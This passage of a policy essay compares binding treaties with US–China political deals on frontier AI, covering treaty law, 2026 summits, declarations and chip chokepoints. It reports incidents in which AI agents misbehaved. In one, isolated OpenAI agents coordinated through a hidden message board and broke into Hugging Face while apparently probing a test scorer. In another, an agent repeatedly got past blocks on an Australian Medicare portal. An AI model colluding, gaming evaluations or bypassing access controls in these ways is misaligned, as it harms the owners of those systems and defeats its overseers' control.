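# Governing frontier AI by many powers: binding international agreements compared with bilateral deals

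## Who builds frontier AI and what makes an agreement binding

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions in most fields of science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies train them, almost all in the United States and China, but the risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, reach every country. Governments disagree about who should make international rules for these models. A deal between the United States and China would cover nearly all of the companies but give other countries no say. Governments also disagree about whether the rules should be legally binding or rest on promises that a government can drop without breaking the law.

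### The companies and the states that host them

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best-known American developers, and DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese one. They depend on chipmakers and cloud providers. Chatham House, a London research institute, names Nvidia and TSMC for chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing, and describes the whole group as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. TSMC, however, is Taiwanese, and American developers train their models largely on chips it makes.

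Nobody has settled how capable a model must be to count as "frontier", so lawmakers tend to use compute, the processing power that goes into training. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies that law's test to twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union. As of 30 July 2026, none of them had a home-grown developer above the threshold. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere were borderline cases, but both fell short. The test is rough because it relies on outsiders' estimates of compute, and because compute measures the effort behind a model better than it measures what the model can do.

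States in this position are middle powers, meaning they have economic or regulatory weight but host no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues describe each as having to govern models built abroad by companies it can neither license nor tax, which is a little too bleak because a state with a large market can still set conditions for selling there. The same paper counts that as real influence. But those conditions apply only after a developer in another country has decided what the model will be able to do.

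Outside China's state-directed laboratories, Chatham House notes, private companies rather than their host governments make the most important decisions about frontier AI. These companies also have far more money than the public bodies that might check them. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. Treaties bind states, and most frontier developers are companies, so a treaty on frontier AI would reach them only through the domestic law of whichever state they operate in.

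### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

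According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that primarily drove the incident was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A law that applies only once a company puts a model on the market would not have covered it. Schwab and colleagues report that in the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

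Incidents like these gave governments a reason to treat frontier AI as a matter of international security, because an accident inside one company could now become an attack on someone else. It is less clear how much the Hugging Face case itself changed. Presidents Trump and Xi had already agreed in May, two months before that case, to open a dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) recalls this agreement in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* and also points to the growing number of incidents. In September, the two governments added a channel for reporting AI incidents, which looks more like a response to the case.

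### What counts as a treaty

Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) gives the standard definition of a treaty: a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law". A treaty may consist of one document or several and can have any title, so a convention, a protocol or an exchange of letters can qualify. States later adopted the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) for agreements that include bodies such as the European Union.

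Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, headed *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. The duty binds only parties, meaning states that have consented to be bound and for which the treaty has taken effect. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A government that ratified an AI treaty and then failed to get the necessary statute through its parliament would still be in breach.

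A political commitment is a public promise by states or companies that creates no legal duty. On paper it can look just like a treaty, with numbered paragraphs, signatures and flags. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that works on clarifying international law, is now drafting guidance on how to tell the two apart. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, explains the draft as it stood in June. The test is what the participants jointly intended:

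1. If the text states whether it is binding, that statement carries great weight. A clause declaring the agreement non-binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter, though other provisions may contradict it. A clause on settling disputes is one that sits oddly beside such a disclaimer.
2. If the text is silent, the reader has to infer the intention from several elements taken together, among them the circumstances in which the states adopted it and how they behaved afterwards.

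An agreement's label does not determine whether it is binding. Fife cites *Somalia v. Kenya*, in which the International Court of Justice treated a "memorandum of understanding" as a binding treaty. The Commission has postponed its list of indicators to a later session, and its members disagreed over whether a non-binding clause should create a formal presumption, so the line between binding and non-binding agreements is still somewhat unclear. The US applies the same principle. Under a federal regulation in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, the parties must intend to be legally bound. The regulation gives the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East–West accord, as an example of a document with only political or moral weight.

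Governments choose the weaker form mostly for speed. The United States told the Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments let it make political commitments with few procedural requirements, according to CRS's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a briefing by the research service of the US Congress. Such instruments can still carry strong moral and political incentives to comply, according to an earlier CRS briefing, *International Law and Agreements*.

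The drawback is that fewer people see what a government has promised. Since 2022 the State Department has had to send Congress the more significant of these texts, but the rule exempts anything made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. That exemption could easily cover an understanding about military AI.

### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first settle a treaty's wording and adopt the text. Unless they agree otherwise, the Vienna Convention requires adoption by consent of every state that took part in the drafting or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote of the states present. Adoption does not yet commit any state to the treaty's duties.

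Signature comes next. Under some treaties it is enough to bind the state, but more ambitious ones usually require ratification as well. In that case, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids it to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. If a treaty capped the compute for any single training run, a signatory that hurried to finish an enormous run before the cap took effect might well be violating that duty, although what counts as defeating a treaty's purpose is open to argument.

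Ratification is the formal act by which a state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it. The state usually does this by giving a document to the treaty's depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the official records. "Acceptance" and "approval" have the same effect as ratification, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A state that did not sign can often join later by "accession", which is equally binding.

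Ratification is an international act, and people often confuse it with the domestic vote that comes before it. In the United States, the Senate consents to a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and the President then ratifies it. Presidents also conclude executive agreements, which bind the country under international law but skip that vote. These rest on a statute, an earlier treaty or the President's own constitutional powers. CRS found that statutes were the most common basis in the State Department's reports for October 2023 to October 2025. A binding AI agreement would therefore not automatically need a two-thirds Senate vote.

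The last step is entry into force, when a treaty starts to bind its parties. Treaties generally set their own condition for this, most often a number of ratifications. If the text is silent, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the negotiating states, so any one of them can block the treaty. Entry into force can take years. States concluded the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

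Ten years is a long time in AI. None of today's general-purpose models existed in 2016. Article 25 of the Convention offers a partial remedy by letting states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. But unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

### How many states, and how binding

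Some bilateral agreements are legally binding and some are not, and the same is true of multilateral agreements. Much of the debate about AI agreements confuses the number of participants with legal force. People say "treaty" when they mean an agreement among many states, and "deal" when they mean an informal one between two.

| | Legally binding | Not legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Bilateral** (two states) | New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty of 2010, which expired in February 2026 | The US–China AI dialogue of 2026 |
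| **Multilateral** (three or more states) | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since 2024 | The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026 |

The United States and Russia accepted legally binding limits on their strategic weapons under New START, even though they were rivals. Before the treaty lapsed, Russia proposed that both sides keep observing its central limits informally, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. This would have kept the same limits but removed the legal duty to observe them. The United States never formally replied.

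The Council of Europe convention in the bottom row is a binding treaty, but like any treaty it can bind only the states that consent to it. The Paris Call has companies among its signatories, which a treaty between states could not have. Calling an agreement "multilateral" also doesn't specify which states took part. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its convention, but Schwab and colleagues point out that none came from Africa or continental East Asia, so China was not among them.

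A third term, "multipolar", is used in two senses. Some writers on AI use it for a future in which many powerful AI systems compete and none dominates. In the phrase "multipolar governance", it means that several states, not only the United States and China, have a real say in making the rules. This is a stricter condition than multilateral membership, because Washington and Beijing could draft a treaty between themselves and then open it to all other states. A hundred states might join and be legally bound without having influenced any of the text.

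## What states have agreed so far, in pairs and in groups

Governments have made many commitments to each other about AI since 2023, but nearly all are political and not legally binding. The chief exception is the Council of Europe's convention. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Larger groups of states have signed longer and more specific texts, but neither the United States nor China, the two countries whose companies train frontier models, has signed the main 2026 texts on the safety of those models.

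### Washington and Beijing before 2026

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began under President Biden. Both governments recognised the need for them in November 2023, and their representatives met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the results as modest.

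A mismatch between the delegations was part of the trouble. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this mismatch to different purposes. Chinese officials seemed to treat the talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much as they had once treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing the technology's risks. If that reading is right, both delegations could have thought the meeting useful and still had little to agree on in writing.

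In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government stated this in its own account of the meeting, and they signed no joint document. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks planned for 2026, still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two governments had reached.

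The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out software that might be used to detect incoming missiles, rank targets or recommend a response to a president. A leader with a few minutes to act and one recommendation on the screen would still have formal control. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance, which is unsurprising because the workings of a nuclear command system are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The promise probably required little change from either side, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide, but it gave them shared wording to build on.

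They didn't build on it for some time. The Asia Society found that the Geneva channel and the State Department position behind it both lapsed when the administration in Washington changed. By early September 2026, more than two years had passed since the Geneva meeting without another official dialogue on AI, which Xiao calls remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

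When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned the agreement first, and China's foreign ministry then confirmed his remarks, as reported in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026).

The public Chinese text on the AI dialogue is an answer that spokesman Guo Jiakun gave at a daily press briefing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo called the leaders' exchanges constructive and said the two powers should promote AI's development and improve its governance for the common welfare of the international community. He gave no date or agenda and did not name the officials who would take part.

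Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cites a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side at a meeting shortly before Xi's state visit. It would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to settle only basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". Any promise about frontier models would depend on that definition.

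The American agenda combined a shared danger with a complaint about China. According to another Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, Washington was worried that a future Chinese model might match Anthropic's Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks. It also wanted to raise allegations that Chinese developers were distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The cyberattack risk is a safety problem for everyone, including China, but Beijing had little reason to discuss distillation as a matter of safety.

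### Two accounts of the Washington summit

At the end of Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, but in separate texts. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version. ChinaTechNews quotes both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the two texts clearly differ.

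| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, which suggests that the meeting planned for September went ahead.

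Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses only "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Under that definition, there might not yet be any "SI incidents" to report through the channel. American officials plainly mean AI in general, so the practical difference between the texts is probably small. In a binding agreement, though, the term would determine what each side had to report, and negotiators would have had to agree on one definition.

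The larger gap is that neither text defines an incident. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the break-in at Hugging Face, or how soon. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about, so a working channel would need a domestic rule requiring developers to inform their own government first.

The channel also would not help other countries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The US could have used a US–China channel to tell Beijing about the incident, but the channel would not have given Australia a right to any information.

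The summit's military outcome was slightly more formal. The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, nonetheless saw the working groups as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Durability would matter, given how the Geneva channel ended.

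Xi asked for more than a channel. Pandey (2026) reports in *Xi-Trump Talks* that at the White House he urged the two countries to use each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. American policy on chips was moving away from such cooperation.

### Shenzhen and humans in military decisions

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting, their third of the year, lasted an hour and took place amid new friction over American limits on advanced AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

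The main result on AI became public the next day, when Bessent gave an interview to the American television channel CNBC. He put the agreement in more than one way, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
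- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing its own target or a missile-defence system that has to fire within seconds. The other two would cover neither unless the action was "major", a word Bessent did not define. "Involved" is just as vague, because it describes both an officer who approves each strike and one who switches on a swarm of drones in the morning and watches it on a screen. The Reuters report also mentions other safeguards but does not list them.

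China's account is even less detailed. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the foreign ministry recorded Xi's call to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence". The ministry described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. Bessent's interview is therefore the main evidence for the military promise. The promise may still be real, and an understanding between leaders can guide officials before anyone writes it down. But if the two governments later disagree about what they promised, they will have no common text to consult.

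Shenzhen covers much more than the 2024 Lima statement, but much less precisely. The Lima statement named one decision and one kind of weapon, and both governments published it.

Bessent said that rivalry over AI would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. These positions are compatible, since states have often limited one weapon while competing over others, but they make it harder to extend the understanding to matters where a limit would make one side lose its lead.

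Much also depends on Trump and Xi themselves. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told her that the two sides might prefer to build trust first on something easier than AI or chips, such as farm trade.

### Trump's rejection of global rules

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, EconoTimes reports. At the United Nations in September, he had already rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026).

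He seems to object to rules that other countries would help write and apply. He has been willing to make promises about AI to Xi, and his government has organised groups of partners around AI supply chains. His position leaves room for a deal between two powers, but very little for a treaty that includes the United States and gives middle powers a say.

Xi has publicly taken the opposite position, calling for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. China gives up little by doing so while the United States refuses, because nobody has yet asked it to accept a draft agreement that would limit Chinese developers.

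### Agreements about the supply chain

The groups that Washington leads focus on control of the inputs to AI. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership covering the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan and South Korea were among the early members. Members hope for investment, joint projects and dependable access to American technology. In return, they agree to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from countries of concern, mainly China.

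In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

Both arrangements are multilateral, and some of their members supply inputs that frontier developers need. Japanese and South Korean companies, for instance, make materials and memory chips used in AI hardware. But a promise to keep technology from China does not limit what an American developer may train, test or release. A middle power that joins gets a more secure place in the American supply chain, but no say over the resulting models unless it bargains for one separately.

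### The United Nations and proposals for new bodies

Every state has a seat at the United Nations, which is its main advantage but also slows it down. In 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules for states or companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled to begin in Geneva in July 2026, lets governments discuss that evidence.

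Aguirre reports that on 21 September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". A day later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged "responsible pacing" of AI in his last speech to leaders at the General Assembly. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the Security Council. All three company heads called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

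The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on all member states. The United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could bind them only with their agreement. A briefing to the Council also falls far short of a decision.

Guterres went further at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he asked for a global framework within a year. A Secretary-General can set a deadline, but only member states can open negotiations. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the request. The "framework" could also turn out to be another political text, which governments might manage in a year. Bringing a treaty into force in that time would be much harder.

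China's leaders proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, with Shanghai as the likely seat, and unveiled it there in July 2026. Its founding text determines what members are bound to do. A charter can be a full treaty and still oblige members only to pay their dues and attend meetings. To affect frontier AI, the charter would have to contain duties about training, testing or reporting, or give the organisation power to adopt them.

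Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed an international body for technological stability. He once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies. Its members agree on standards without a treaty, and national authorities decide whether to write them into domestic rules. If Carney has this model in mind, the new body could start quickly, but it would depend heavily on American and Chinese regulators taking part.

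### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The most widely backed new political statement on frontier models in 2026 came from Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) was published on 21 September. Its signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remained open for signature, and Stanciuc (2026) counted twenty-one countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

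The United States and China did not sign. France, Britain and Japan were also missing from the first list.

The signatories begin with recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and breaking into real systems. They then make three requests, each to a different audience:

1. They want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
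2. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. They call on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

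It is odd to ask companies for "mandatory" testing, because testing becomes mandatory when a legislature or regulator requires it. The leaders who signed the request head governments that could require it at home. Testing before deployment would also have done little about the Hugging Face case, which arose during an internal test.

The third request is the most ambitious. No other political text from that autumn proposes an institution with a role in verification, and a meeting triggered by a threshold would give governments a reason to act before an accident. But the signatories set no threshold or date and promised only to explore the idea.

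The second request partly explains why the list is so broad. A country without its own testing institute can't judge a developer's assurances, and the text offers such countries a share in the means to do so. This is closer to multipolar governance than anything in the US–China record, although the signatories have not yet said who would pay.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed that week's calls at the UN but argued that they did not go far enough. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for serious harm and bar them from its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. He also called for a halt to work on AI that improves itself. Countries could take most of these steps without an international agreement, so whether they do is a fair test of how serious the signatories were.

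The absence of both leading powers is fairly new. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of the first AI safety summit, in Britain. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the United States joined twenty-six other countries and the EU in a ministerial statement, according to the UK government, but China stayed out. The ministers agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to someone building chemical or biological weapons. China signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States refused.

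### The Paris Call of 9 November

Seven weeks after the Finnish and Norwegian text, President Macron brought governments and companies together in Paris and by video. The French presidency published the result on its site as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

Sources differ on who signed. The count of six countries and ten companies comes from *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The official copy in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Dutch list is the better guide because the Netherlands signed. Only five of its states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) were also on the first list for the September call.

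Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc notes that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The Dutch list includes OpenAI and Anthropic but no Chinese developer. The Paris Call therefore has promises from companies that train frontier models, which the September text lacked.

The developers' firmest promise is to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face case, but not copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download, once someone else is running them. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models but offer no specific remedy.

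The language on outside testing is softer than it was in September. The September text called for mandatory tests and sufficient access for evaluators. In Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A developer that already gives an outside evaluator access could sign without changing anything. The softer language may have been necessary to get companies to take part.

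The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. How much this requires depends on the country, and it requires nothing of a company where the authorities have neither established nor recognised standards for frontier models.

The commitments on information are more practical. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would let outsiders compare models. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. On incidents, the signatories saw value in better reporting between companies and governments, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for any of these steps and no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the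 declaration was too weak, Stanciuc reports.

The Paris text has no clause on its legal status, but the participants seem to have intended a political commitment. Companies signed alongside states, many of the verbs are hedged, and there is no procedure for ratification or entry into force.

Britain and Norway were more explicit three days later. The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ends with a declaration that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The two ministers committed to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, defence and the testing of advanced models, and named the agencies that would do the work. The United States and China have published nothing as detailed about their own dialogue, though far more depends on it.

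### The agreements side by side

The table leaves out the proposed bodies and Guterres's request because they are not yet commitments by states to act on frontier AI. For the September call, "Absentees" means those missing from its first list.

| Agreement | Members | Notable absentees | What they promise | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lima statement**, November 2024 | United States, China | All other nuclear powers | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment | None |
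| **US–China dialogue and incident channel**, May and September 2026 | United States, China | All other states | Talks on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | Political commitment, in separate texts | None |
| **Shenzhen understanding**, November 2026 | United States, China | All other states | Human involvement in major military operations, by Bessent's account | Political commitment, with no joint text on this point | None |
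| **Supply-chain agreement**, November 2026 | United States and eight partners | China | To identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks | Apparently a political commitment | None reported |
| **UN panel and Global Dialogue** | Open to all UN members | None by design, but the United States rejects global rules | Scientific assessment and discussion | No power to make binding rules | The panel assesses evidence, not compliance |
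| **A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models**, September 2026 | Twenty countries and the European Commission at first | United States, China, France, Britain, Japan | Calls for testing, shared incident reports and a possible international institution | Political commitment | None yet; the proposed institution would enable verification |
| **Paris Call**, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Shutdown mechanisms, disclosure of risks, published evaluations | Political commitment | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
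| **UK–Norway statement**, November 2026 | United Kingdom, Norway | All other states | To explore cooperation on computing, defence and testing | Expressly non-binding | None |

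## Whether an agreement between two powers is enough

American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models, so the two governments could settle a great deal between themselves. The case for bringing in other states has five premises:

1. Harm from frontier AI crosses borders.
2. Other states hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain, meaning steps that nobody else can easily replace.
3. States outside a deal can catch up, or take in developers that want to escape it.
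4. A deal between two leaders can end with either of them.
5. The countries left out have a claim to a say.

One reason to include the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea is that they control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The argument that affected countries should have a say would extend membership to every affected country. An agreement might therefore need more than two members but still work with far fewer than 190.

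### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI had an internal model search online for information on public medicine spending, and it got into the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that the portal had blocked the model repeatedly before the model found a way round (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference* transcript, 2026).

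A minister later tabled in parliament nearly a hundred pages of emails and messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline. The agent, which ran without a public model's usual safeguards, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then read parts of program files and settings in the Medicare portal, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords.

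The Australian government learned of the breach from an email on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the company took up to 55 days to notice it and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI had planned to finish investigating before it briefed the agencies, but now accepts that it should have shared its early findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the government then took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

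The US–China incident channel runs only between those two governments, so Australia would not have learned of the incident any sooner through it. An agreement that gave Australia a right to prompt notice could have eliminated most of the 29-day delay. Eliminating the other 55 days would have required obliging the developer to monitor its own agents more closely.

Australia could have received prompt notice without a multilateral treaty. An American law could require developers to warn any foreign government whose systems their agents enter, and an Australian law could require the same of every company operating in Australia. Albanese said the breach would inform his government's planned legislation on AI standards. The two allies could also have agreed to notify each other. These measures work well for a single incident with one victim and one identifiable developer, and the damage here was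 small.

Bilateral deals work less well when an incident could affect many countries. If thirty countries each wanted a right to notice from both Washington and Beijing, they would need sixty bilateral deals, and a small country would have little to offer in exchange for one. A common duty to notify would also cover the victims of an incident whose source nobody has yet identified, because the developer's own government would have to work out who was affected.

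### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

An advanced AI chip depends on work in several countries:

- **Lithography:** ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light.
- **Fabrication and packaging:** TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, also happens there in nearly all cases.
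- **Memory:** SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Micron, an American company, is the other large supplier.

WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells supply-chain data, counts five jurisdictions that each control a necessary stage of AI chip production. If any one stops, the others cannot make up for it. Suppliers also have little spare capacity. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC and the main memory suppliers have far more orders than they can fill in 2026, and that some customers have offered double the usual price.

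The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could use their position in the chip supply chain to enforce an agreement. If Washington and Beijing capped their own developers, they would want to stop anyone else from buying enough chips to overtake them, and that would require those three governments' export laws. Taiwan already restricts chip exports under rules that had centred on blacklisted companies, and in June 2026 it was considering a criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China (James, 2026, *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*).

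States with no chip industry can matter too if chips pass through them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but the mismatch does not prove it.

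The same states could also bargain. For example, the Dutch government might make its help with export controls conditional on a seat in the negotiations.

The strength of that threat depends on Washington. ASML's machines contain American components, and the United States applies its export rules to some foreign goods made with American technology. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military support. Washington has generally got the cooperation it wanted on chips by pressing these governments one at a time, without offering them a say in anything else. Refusing to supply chips would hurt their own companies first, and it would not affect the millions of chips already running in data centres.

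The leverage over China may also shrink. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three-fold to nine-fold over the same period. Together, these give Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. On those figures, the chokepoint will last at least until the end of the decade, long enough to matter for any agreement now under discussion.

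The chokepoint argument is therefore a good reason to involve three particular governments, but a weak reason for a treaty open to everyone. Taiwan, the most important of the three, can't easily sign. It has no seat at the United Nations, most states do not recognise it, and China would object to its joining a treaty as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and negotiators would probably need a similar formula for AI, or a parallel promise from Taipei.

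### How long a two-power cap would last

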